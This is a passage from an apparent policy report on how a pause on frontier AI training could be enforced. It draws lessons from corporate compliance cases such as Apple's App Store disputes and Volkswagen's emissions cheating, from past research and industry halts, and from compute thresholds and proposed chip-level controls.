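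Higher courts suspended the injunction during Apple's appeals, and it took effect in January 2024. A later appeals court opinion, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Smith, 2025), describes how Apple's staff had prepared by studying two proposals. Under the first, Apple would charge nothing on purchases made through links but restrict the links' wording, appearance and position. Under the second, it would lift most of those restrictions and charge 27%. After estimating the effect of each on revenue, Apple combined the 27% charge with the restrictions.

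A developer paid Apple $3 on a $10 purchase inside an app. If the customer followed a link to buy on the web instead, the developer paid Apple $2.70 plus a card-processing fee to someone else, which Apple knew would be more than the 30 cents saved. Developers would also lose customers, because everyone who followed a link saw a warning that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web. Apple had calculated how many customers would have to give up before links became unprofitable for developers. The judge found no evidence that any developer had used a link on those terms.

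Apple told the court it had complied. Epic complained two months later, and at a hearing in May 2024 the judge began to suspect that Apple was hiding how it had reached its decision. She ordered Apple to produce all relevant documents. Apple claimed many were confidential legal advice, but it withdrew most of those claims or the court rejected them. The documents showed that Apple had chosen the commission in July 2023, six months before the date on the consultants' report that supposedly justified it.

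On 30 April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Finds Willful Violation Of Injunction By Apple* (2025) reports that she found a senior executive had given false testimony, and that she referred Apple and one of its officers for criminal investigation. This time her order listed what Apple could not do, including charge any commission on linked purchases. Apple changed its American rules within days and, according to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*, let developers link without commission while it appealed.

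The judge held Apple in contempt 15 months after the injunction took effect. A six-month pause enforced at that speed would have ended nine months before a court ruled that a company had broken it. The judge in Apple's case also needed repeated hearings and the company's internal documents to establish bad faith, even though anyone could read its new terms on the first day.

Apple has a serious legal argument. The appeals court acknowledged that the original injunction did not mention commissions, but it upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 because a company can be in contempt for defeating an order's purpose even if it follows the wording. The court also ruled that a complete ban on commissions, in its existing form, went too far as a contempt sanction, and sent that question back to the lower court. Work on setting a permitted fee had not begun by mid-2026, according to Business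 Standard's *US Supreme Court to hear Apple's appeal of contempt*.

The Supreme Court will hear Apple's contempt appeal on 11 January 2027, as Perlman (2026) reports in *Justices To Hear Apple App Store Contempt Case In January*. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Epic Games tells Supreme Court that Apple was rightly held in contempt*, Apple says that for over 140 years courts have required that there be no fair doubt about a violation before finding contempt, while Epic says contempt is for companies that knowingly break orders, as it believes Apple did. The Justice Department backs at least part of Apple's argument, but thinks the lower courts were right about some of the restrictions on links.

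The ruling could affect how a pause order has to be written. Suppose a judge orders Larch to stop its forbidden run, and Larch starts several smaller runs, intending to combine their results. If Apple wins, Larch could argue that the order didn't clearly forbid this. A judge would then have to issue a second order, and the smaller runs might be finished by then. An order that defined a run to include all related training would avoid much of this problem whether or not Apple wins.

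### What changed after the European decisions

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules for the largest platforms, including Apple's and Meta's. In January 2024 Apple announced that it would allow rival app stores on iPhones in Europe, as the Act required. But developers who chose its new terms had to pay €0.50 a year for each installation after the first million. The developer of a free app with three million installations would have owed Apple €1 million a year. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) finds that each of Apple's concessions came with new terms that helped it keep its market position.

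In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act (European Commission, *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). Apple had restricted how developers told customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, though the Act required it to let them do so free of charge (Munch, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*, 2025). Meta had failed to offer users a real choice of a service that used less of their data. The Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Apple's fine equalled about 13 hours of its revenue, based on the previous financial year.

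Apple (2026) announced in August 2026 that new terms from 1 October would resolve its disagreements with the Commission. *Apple revamps EU App Store fees to resolve regulatory dispute* (Avcioglu, 2026) lists a 26% commission on purchases through Apple's own system, 20% through another in-app payment system, and 15% when a developer sends users to a website to pay. For apps from outside the App Store, developers pay 5% instead of a charge per installation. The Commission welcomed the terms as the result of a close dialogue and said it would monitor how Apple applied them (ABC Color, *La CE da la bienvenida a las nuevas condiciones de Apple*, 2026).

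Epic objected that the law entitles developers to link for free and will lose its meaning if the Commission accepts a 15% charge (Astera, *ЕС одобрил изменения App Store, Epic Games назвала новые сборы Apple «мусорными»*). The Commission may distinguish between charging for a link and charging for the sale that follows. Even if that is right, Apple's duties had been in force for nearly 31 months before it reached terms that the regulator would welcome, and it collected other fees during that time.

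Meta has also changed its service in stages. From November 2023, it let European users choose between paying for a version without advertisements and allowing their data to be used for advertising. It introduced a revised model in January 2026, after the fine. In March, the European consumer organisation BEUC said that Meta was still making only minor adjustments, and asked the Commission to impose periodic fines until Meta complied (Dinheiro Vivo, *Organização dos Consumidores da UE alerta que modelo da Meta viola normas*). Such fines would suit a pause better than a single large one, because the cost of disobeying would grow for as long as a company continued the forbidden work.

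The Commission can act faster when it fears lasting damage. Meta banned AI assistants made by other companies from WhatsApp, then replaced the ban with fees. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission did not accept that the fees restored meaningful access, and ordered Meta to bring back the earlier conditions for up to three years while it investigated. A pause law could also allow interim orders, to stop a disputed training run before the dispute is resolved.

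Ordinary proceedings are much slower, even over small matters. In April 2024 the Commission began investigating whether Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content. Reporting took 11 to 20 clicks. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promise to reduce this to two clicks legally binding and gave the company four months to comply (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*). Meta faced a possible fine estimated at more than €12 billion (TechCentral.ie, *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*). The threat secured the promise without a fine, but the process will have taken 35 months from the start of the investigation to the deadline.

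### TikTok's suppliers and a president who would not enforce the law

In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. If it did not, American companies could no longer distribute, update or host the app. Companies that broke this ban faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each user who got or kept access as a result. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty was $850 billion.

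The Supreme Court upheld the law on Friday 17 January. The outgoing Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to Donald Trump, who was to take office on Monday and had promised to save TikTok. Apple and Google nevertheless removed the app from their American app stores on Saturday evening, a few hours before the deadline. TikTok also shut down its service, saying that officials had not given its suppliers enough assurance to keep it running.

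Apple had spent the previous year working around the Epic injunction, but it obeyed the TikTok law early. The obvious difference is that it had less to lose. Apple could easily do without its commission from TikTok, whereas links to outside payment threatened one of its most profitable businesses. The TikTok law also named the app and the date, and anyone with a phone could see whether an app store had obeyed.

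The service was offline for about 14 hours. On Sunday, Trump said he would issue an order delaying the ban and that suppliers would not be liable for keeping TikTok online before the order. He was still a private citizen, but TikTok came back the same day with hosting from companies including Oracle. Apple and Google did not restore the app until 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

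Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then extended the delay several times. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that a sale was making real progress. Letters released in July 2025 showed that Bondi had told suppliers the government was giving up its claims against them altogether. No court made the administration enforce the law, and American courts rarely review a decision not to prosecute. ByteDance transferred control of much of the American business to a group of mostly non-Chinese investors on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the deadline.

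Suppliers therefore enforced the law more reliably than the government did. Apple and Google acted without an inspection or lawsuit because they had little to gain from helping TikTok and a great deal to lose. A pause law could impose similar penalties on cloud companies that hosted a forbidden training run. Larch's cloud provider would probably cut off Larch's access to chips much sooner than Larch would give it up. This would not work on Google, which owns its data centres. Suppliers are also less reliable when customers can secretly resell the goods, as they can with chips.

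Suppliers obey whoever can punish them. Once officials promised not to penalize TikTok's suppliers, those companies had no reason to keep blocking the app, even though Congress had passed the ban by large majorities and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld it. A president who disliked a pause could presumably end it by promising not to enforce it. Congress could make this harder by letting state attorneys general or private citizens sue suppliers as well, so that one official's promise would no longer protect them.

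### Duties that outsiders cannot easily check

A New York City law, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation.

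In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The others may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers could not distinguish employers that used no such tool from those that were hiding one, a problem they called "null compliance". Employers also have a reason to decide that the law does not cover them, because an unfavourable audit could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

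The city did not find out much more about compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline and reported that staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

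Most of these employers are not technology companies, and few would suffer much by publishing an audit. The case is still relevant to rules that require an AI developer to classify its own work. If a pause exempted safety research, or covered only models that a company considered much more capable than its last, outsiders would have the same trouble telling whether the company was complying or had classified its work to avoid the rule. They would also have less evidence than in New York, where they can check employers' websites, because a developer's internal use of its models leaves no public trace.

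### How Volkswagen hid a breach

Carmakers work under some of the most detailed rules of any industry. American regulators must certify that each model meets exact numerical emissions limits before anyone can sell it. Volkswagen still sold diesel cars in the United States for about seven years with software designed to cheat the test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise a laboratory test, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

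The regulators' tests could not reveal this, because the cars passed them. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, drove three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, with measuring equipment on board. Both Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen spent more than a year offering false explanations and carried out a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

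Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States in 2017, two of its employees went to prison there, and the affair has cost it more than €30 billion. Managers who expected to pay that much would never have approved the software, so they must have thought discovery very unlikely. By Becker's condition, even a ruinous fine does little to deter if the chance of paying it seems close to zero.

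The number of people who know about a forbidden training run is a poor guide to whether regulators will hear of it. This weakens the argument that AI companies would obey a pause because too many people would know about a violation for it to stay secret. Volkswagen's engineers and several managers knew about its emissions-cheating software for years, but no employee exposed it until August 2015, when one ignored his superiors' instructions and told California officials, who already had strong evidence. Bosch, which supplied the engine-control software, reportedly warned Volkswagen in 2007 that using it this way would be illegal, but continued to supply it. AI researchers may be more willing to speak out, since many already do so publicly and can easily find other jobs.

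Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests because it knew the test conditions in advance. A frontier developer could cheat in a similar way if evaluators always visited at agreed times or measured the same few machines. The researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring the same pollution under conditions it had not prepared for. A data centre inspector might similarly compare the company's records with its electricity use or its supplier's bills.

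### What obedience depended on

| Case | How clear was the duty? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Possible or actual penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's app stores | Named app and fixed date | Immediately | Up to $5,000 per user | Removal before the deadline |
| Apple, American injunction | Clear on links, silent on fees | The terms, but not the reasons for them | Contempt after 15 months | Links that developers had no reason to use |
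| Apple and Meta, Digital Markets Act | Disputed | Mostly | €500 million and €200 million | Partial changes over several years |
| Facebook, privacy order | Broad | Rarely | $5 billion after seven years | Alleged breach of the next order too |
| New York City employers | Employers decide whether it applies | Hardly ever | Up to $1,500 a day | 18 posted audits among 391 employers |
| Volkswagen | Exact numerical limit | Only in road tests | More than €30 billion, years later | Deliberate cheating |

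A clear duty was not enough to ensure compliance, since Volkswagen broke a rule as clear as any in the table. Visible conduct was not enough either. Developers could see Apple's commission on the day it appeared, but Apple kept charging it until a judge specifically forbade it. Large penalties had little effect when they were uncertain or distant. Companies complied fastest when the duty was clear, a breach would have been obvious, the penalty was enormous, and the companies that had to act did not much mind doing so. The removal of TikTok met all four conditions, so it is impossible to tell from that case which mattered most.

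Apple and Volkswagen both worked hard to avoid rules that threatened an important source of income or a major sales plan. A pause would pose the same kind of threat to a frontier developer. The evidence therefore favours putting part of the duty on suppliers with less at stake, and writing the rule so that a breach is a matter of fact, as with a limit on computing operations. Someone outside the company would still have to count the operations.

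American and European enforcement usually took between one and seven years to produce a result, and sometimes longer. That delay can be acceptable for an app store, because the regulator can still correct the terms and make the company repay some of its gains. But once a forbidden training run has finished, a fine does not remove the resulting model. A pause order would need to take effect as quickly as the Commission's interim measures or the TikTok deadline, with most of the legal argument left until afterwards.

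### The cases nobody hears about

These examples are a biased sample, so counting them would make large companies look more defiant than they are. Reporters and courts pay far more attention to the rules a company breaks than to the many it follows. The Irish list contains only organisations that the regulator fined, so it doesn't show how many others obeyed the same law.

Apple quietly complied with a European rule it had opposed, which requires new phones to charge through a common socket, USB-C, from 28 December 2024. It launched its first iPhone with the socket in September 2023 and withdrew older models from sale in the EU when the rule took effect. A phone either has the socket or does not, so Apple could not try an equivalent of the 27% commission. The change also cost Apple little compared with what it earned from the App Store. Companies probably obey many rules like this one, but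 such rules seldom feature in arguments about enforcement.

Successful secret breaches also go unreported, which biases the record in the other direction. A list of law-abiding carmakers made in 2013 could have included Volkswagen, whose emissions cheating became public only in 2015. The New York studies partly avoid the first bias, because the investigators chose which employers to check before they knew what they would find. They are still subject to the second, because a missing audit could mean either that the employer had nothing to audit or that it had hidden the tool. Nobody has a comparable sample of large technology companies under expensive orders to stop something, so the record is much better evidence of which conditions encourage obedience than of how often companies obey.

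## Halts imposed on other industries

Four past halts resemble a pause on frontier AI more closely than most orders to technology companies do, because each stopped a whole kind of work for months. Biologists suspended some genetic experiments in 1974. The US government halted deepwater drilling in 2010 and stopped funding some virus research in 2014, and aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. All four largely held, but for different reasons, only some of which would apply to frontier AI.

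### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that the result might be dangerous. Berg shelved the experiment, but this did not hold back the field. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that another of Berg's students, John Morrow, cloned animal genes in bacteria in 1973 with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer.

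In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Paul Berg asked all researchers to stop the experiments it considered most dangerous. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these experiments used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The committee had no power to punish anyone. Many scientists protested, but Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) says "the moratorium was universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports the same.

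No breach of the recombinant DNA moratorium came to light, but nobody inspected the laboratories. Biologists had little to gain from a secret breach, because scientists get credit for experiments by publishing them. This reasoning does not apply to military laboratories. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) cites evidence that the Soviet Union used recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, but the evidence does not show that the work took place during the moratorium.

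The biologists acted partly out of goodwill, but many also feared that Congress would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. They met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where a law professor described what might happen to them if their work hurt someone. Grace reports that his talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day.

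Opponents argued against the moratorium but never challenged it in court. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the original appeal and then changed his mind. He, Cohen and another Nobel laureate, Joshua Lederberg, voted against the Asilomar recommendations, which passed overwhelmingly. The conference ended the halt after about seven months. It proposed stricter safety rules for riskier experiments and still ruled out a few experiments entirely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

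By then the research had commercial potential. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. But Grace found that companies, which the rules did not bind, followed them more carefully than most universities did. Companies had more money to spend on safety. The rules also let them keep working, so their compliance is weak evidence that they would obey a rule requiring them to stop.

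### Deepwater drilling, 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted almost three months. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His department stopped work on 33 wells, writing to the operator of each, and refused to consider new applications to drill in more than 500 feet of water. An operator would have found it hard to keep drilling in secret, because floating rigs are enormous and the government knew where each one was.

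Hornbeck Offshore, which ran supply vessels for nearly all of those operators, sued on 7 June along with about 40 other companies. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium, ruling that the department had probably failed to justify it properly. Salazar had relied on a safety report that cited a review by seven outside experts, but five of them had never reviewed or agreed to a six-month halt.

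The rigs could now lawfully resume drilling, but they apparently stayed idle. The appeals court's final opinion, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), describes a meeting six days after the injunction at which companies asked whether they could restart. An official replied that the department intended to issue a second moratorium. An industry lawyer at the meeting took this as a signal not to spend money on resuming. Most of the rigs waited in the Gulf, but Diamond Offshore, a drilling contractor, sent one to Egypt and another to the Republic of Congo.

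Salazar issued the second order on 12 July, with the same scope as the first and a much longer explanation. He lifted it on 12 October, a few weeks early, but companies still needed permits, and the department did not approve one for the suspended type of well until 28 February 2011. Because the department controlled permits, a six-month halt lasted nine months without a further order.

Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011. JURIST's *Federal judge finds US government in contempt for drilling moratorium* (2011) quotes his view that each step it took after the injunction "showcases its defiance". He later awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs. The appeals court reversed him in November 2012 and issued a revised opinion the following April. Southwick accepted that the department had set out to avoid the injunction's effect, but held that Feldman had forbidden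 it only to enforce the May order, not to issue a new one, even an identical one. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, warning that the ruling might encourage people to find creative ways around court orders. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) welcomed the reversal and accused both Elrod and Feldman of too little respect for the executive branch.

A government can therefore lose the initial court ruling and still keep an industry stopped, at least when its mistake was explaining the halt poorly. Southwick noted that the case would have been very different if Feldman had found that the department lacked the authority to order a halt. A president who ordered a training pause without a suitable statute would lack that authority, and a better explanation would not fix the problem.

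The oil companies also had more reason than an AI developer would to stay idle for the 20 days between the injunction and the second order. Restarting a rig is expensive, but a developer can resume training from a saved copy of its model. Larch, three weeks into its three-month run, could have completed more than a quarter of its remaining training in those 20 days.

### Research on dangerous viruses, 2014–17

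On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* attributes the decision to safety incidents at government laboratories.

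The government enforced the pause through its funding. It stopped work under its contracts but only asked scientists who already held grants to pause voluntarily. The restriction did not cover privately funded researchers, who could lawfully continue, and the U.S. Government (2014) could only "encourage" them to join.

NIH identified 18 projects that the pause might affect and asked the scientists leading them to judge whether it applied to their own experiments (U.S. Government, 2014). The funding agency would decide unclear cases one by one. Grace found that biologists in the 1970s tended to think their own experiments were safe even when they worried about other people's. Pollack, who had raised the alarm about Mertz's plan, said he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. A government that relied on such judgements would presumably learn of a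 breach only from a grant report, a published paper or a colleague.

The scope was hard to apply because officials had to judge what a virus might become before anyone had made it. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover a bat coronavirus project that EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, ran with a laboratory in Wuhan. Scientists and members of Congress were still arguing about that decision years later. Casar's bill to outlaw superintelligent AI would raise the same difficulty.

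Researchers objected to the U.S. pause on risky disease research and applied for exemptions, which agency heads could grant for work urgently needed for public health or national security. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many of them and left them unsure how to proceed, though the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called it "really excellent news". According to Francis Collins, then NIH's director, the pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later allowed 10 of them to go ahead.

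Officials planned to end the pause on gain-of-function research within a year, but it lasted 38 months, until December 2017, when the government adopted a new process for reviewing such research. Scientists had earlier announced a voluntary 60-day halt to research on H5N1 bird flu, in January 2012, and it lasted a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Neither halt could end until people agreed on what should replace it, which took much longer than they expected. Companies that had agreed to a six-month AI pause would be less patient than scientists whose salaries did not depend on the paused work.

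### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day and the European Union the day after that. Daniel Elwell, the acting head of America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), at first said the agency had no basis for grounding the plane, but it did so a day later, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

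Elwell cited new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite data on the flight path, which suggested that the two crashes might share a cause. But Miller and Gillies (2019) point out that he issued the order hours after Canada joined some 40 other countries in barring the plane. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) described the order as a retreat. AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reports that Boeing recommended suspending flights worldwide while insisting that the plane was safe.

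The order covered every MAX flight by an American airline or in American airspace. A plane already in the air could land at its next planned stop but not take off again. Airlines could still get permission to fly empty planes to storage. Compliance was almost complete because violations would have been hard to hide. Air traffic controllers follow each flight, anyone with a flight-tracking app can do the same, and airlines have to list flights publicly to sell seats on them.

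The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) set small fines, with a maximum of $13,333 a flight for small businesses and most individuals. But an airline that ignored the order could lose its operating certificate, and so the right to fly any of its aircraft. Airlines had 60 days to ask a court to review the order, but they parked those planes instead, since few passengers would have wanted to board them.

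The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months in the United States. Before the plane could return, Boeing had to change its design, and the FAA had to approve each American airline's revised pilot training. The FAA also kept the job of certifying newly built planes. Commercial MAX flights did not resume in China until January 2023. Boeing kept building the plane during the grounding until January 2020, when it had about 400 undelivered planes in storage. An AI company banned from releasing models could likewise keep training them and have them ready to sell when the ban ended.

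The same licensing system had missed the fault that caused the crashes. Software on the MAX could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about this software. The FAA had also left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* blames the concealment on pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing's main rival. Regulators could see every flight, but not what Boeing knew about its own plane. An AI regulator would be in a worse position, since it would have to find out whether a company was training a model and how dangerous the model was.

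### Comparing the conditions

| Halt | Who had to stop | Could outsiders see a breach? | What the authorities already controlled | Commercial stakes | Foreign competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small scientific field | Mainly through publication | Research grants | Small, but growing | Foreign scientists stopped too |
| Deepwater drilling | Operators of 33 wells, and anyone seeking a permit | Yes | Leases and permits | Large, but the oil stayed where it was | Rigs could move abroad |
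| Virus research | 21 projects | Mainly through reports and papers | Federal funding | Small | Foreign laboratories could continue |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Three American airlines, and others worldwide | Immediately | Certificates for airlines, pilots and planes | Very large for Boeing | Airbus could take orders, but foreign regulators acted first |
| Frontier training | Five to ten American companies | Not easily without inside access | No licence to train | Most of a developer's future sales | Chinese developers, 6 to 12 months behind at most |

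The closest similarity is the small number of actors. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees thought the small size of the molecular biology field had made the 1974 agreement easier to reach, and frontier AI has fewer decision-makers than that field had. But Rees also thought that greater competition and commercial pressure would make such an agreement harder now, and both are much stronger among AI companies than they were among biologists.

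Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, rightly presents Asilomar as a case in which scientists solved the kind of problem that Larch and Rowan faced, but their case was fairly easy. A biologist who waited seven months lost some time and perhaps the credit for a discovery, whereas an AI company that paused could lose its customers. Berg doubted that his model would work for later controversies, which were often "beset with economic self-interest" and disagreements over values. He was thinking of stem cells and genetically modified crops, but his concern about economic self-interest applies at least as well to AI.

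His objection applies mainly to voluntary halts. Oil companies and airlines stopped despite having a great deal of money at stake, because the government could see what they were doing and already controlled the permits they needed. The US government has no equivalent control over frontier training, and withholding research grants would have little effect on a company with billions of dollars in revenue. A pause law could create a licence, but the FAA and the Interior Department had staff, records and working relationships with their industries long before they ordered anyone to stop.

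The other big difference is how easily an inspector can see a breach. A rig drilling or a plane flying during a halt is itself a breach, but an inspector who sees a large data centre running still has to find out what its chips are doing.

In 2019 foreign regulators pushed the United States towards grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, because it was embarrassing to keep flying a plane that most other countries had barred, whereas American officials cite foreign competition as a reason not to halt AI development. An obvious AI disaster might create a similar push to stop, particularly if China restricted its own companies first. But the two 737 MAX crashes gave every regulator the same evidence about one product, and a pause meant to prevent the first AI disaster would have no such evidence. Asilomar is the only one of the four halts that people agreed to before anything had gone wrong.

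Historians and other scholars have warned against making too much of the Asilomar precedent. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, describes the meeting's reputation as "near-mythic". Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, copied some of Asilomar's faults, since it too began with an invitation-only conference. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) contrasts the scientists who raised the alarm in 1974 with the very rich company owners who are raising it now, about techniques that only their own companies have mastered. The owners' position gives outsiders more reason to distrust the warning, but it also means they could carry out the pause they are asking for.

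Asilomar also succeeded partly because its organisers limited the discussion to safety, excluding biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four participants who were not scientists recalled that people who met 25 years later agreed it had worked only because of this limit. Negotiators could not easily narrow talks on an AI pause in the same way, because military rivalry and market share are among the main reasons companies and governments give for refusing one.

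Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) argues that a better precedent came the year after the Asilomar conference, when Cambridge, Massachusetts, was deciding whether to let Harvard build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The city held up the work while a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, spent months hearing evidence. The board allowed the research with safeguards much like those from Asilomar, and biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, partly because they knew what the rules would be. A frontier developer would be less likely to accept a single state's decision than Harvard was to accept the city's, because Harvard could not leave Cambridge, while the developer can rent chips almost anywhere.

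## Technical studies: what can be checked or blocked without the company's help

A developer could not hide a frontier training run by moving it to another state, because the run would still need tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a small city. A government can find such a site and cut its power without the developer's cooperation. Determining what the chips are doing while the site stays open is much harder. Most of the devices researchers have proposed for this do not exist yet, so an authority enforcing a pause tomorrow would depend on inspectors, records and employees willing to talk.

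### Finding the building

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). An Nvidia H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the servers, networking and cooling. If the hypothetical Larch uses H100s, its 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts. The largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, has about 946 megawatts of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A site like that needs a very large grid connection or its own gas turbines, and its cooling equipment is visible from above.

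New high-end AI chips are also easy to trace, because a few factories make virtually all of them and only a handful of suppliers provide the memory and machines those factories need. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

Cutting the power works today against any developer, including one that owns its data centres, provided the government has the legal authority and the electricity supplier obeys. But the chips that train Larch's next model also run its products, so customers would lose service. Barnett therefore treats switching off whole sites as a last resort. The more precise methods all try to stop training while leaving the products running.

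### From a threshold to chips and days

To look for a run of 10^26 operations, an inspector must first convert that figure into chips and days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format widely used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of the maximum. One chip then performs 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 operations a day, or about 3.5 × 10^19, and reaching 10^26 takes 2.9 million chip-days.

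| H100s in use | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |

After three weeks, Larch has used 7.3 × 10^25 operations and is still within the limit. It will exceed the limit on day 29. An inspector who arrived in the third week would find nothing unlawful unless the statute also banned starting a run that the company planned to take past the limit.

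The statute would also have to define what counts as an operation, because newer chips are more than twice as fast as the H100 and a less precise number format can double the speed again. It would need to state whether later rounds of training count towards the total.

Low limits are harder to police than high ones because reaching them takes fewer chips, and far more buildings hold 1,000 chips than 100,000. A company with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations but only 29 days to reach 10^24, the limit in the draft treaty behind Plan S.

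In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues still prefer to trigger a pause with a compute limit rather than a test of dangerous abilities. Like Pachocki, they doubt that tests can catch unforeseen dangers, and a regulator can measure computation before the model is finished. They would let regulators lower the limit quickly when a new model matched older ones with less computation. Regulators would then need capability tests, but only to adjust the limit.

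### A pause button built into the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom founded the campaign group PauseAI, argue that a pause needs controls inside chips, tracking of chips from factory to user, and laws on who may make, buy and sell them. They call this combination a "Compute Pause Button". The controls inside chips are the most ambitious part, and none is in use for this purpose.

| Control | How it would work | Readiness, by their estimates | Weakness against an unwilling company |
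|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed supervisor | A second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, checks every job | Concept, several years of research | The company must accept new or refitted chips |
| Operation cap | The chip counts its operations and stops at a limit | Depends on the sealed supervisor | A company could split a large run into smaller ones |
| Offline licence | The chip stops unless an authority renews its allowance | Within a year, through a firmware update | Tampering and forged licences |
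| Fixed sets | Slow connections keep groups of chips from training together | Under a year | Training over slow connections is improving |
| Model locking | The chip encrypts the finished model until an authority releases the key | One to five years | The developer can still use the model internally |

The offline licence comes closest to a pause button. The developer needs permission to continue, so the authority can stop a run by not renewing the licence. Intel already uses a similar method to unlock features on some processors after sale. But a simple allowance covers everything the chip does, so refusing to renew it would shut down Larch's products along with its training. Larch could also decline to install the update on chips it already had. Manufacturers could build the licence into new chips, but that would take longer.

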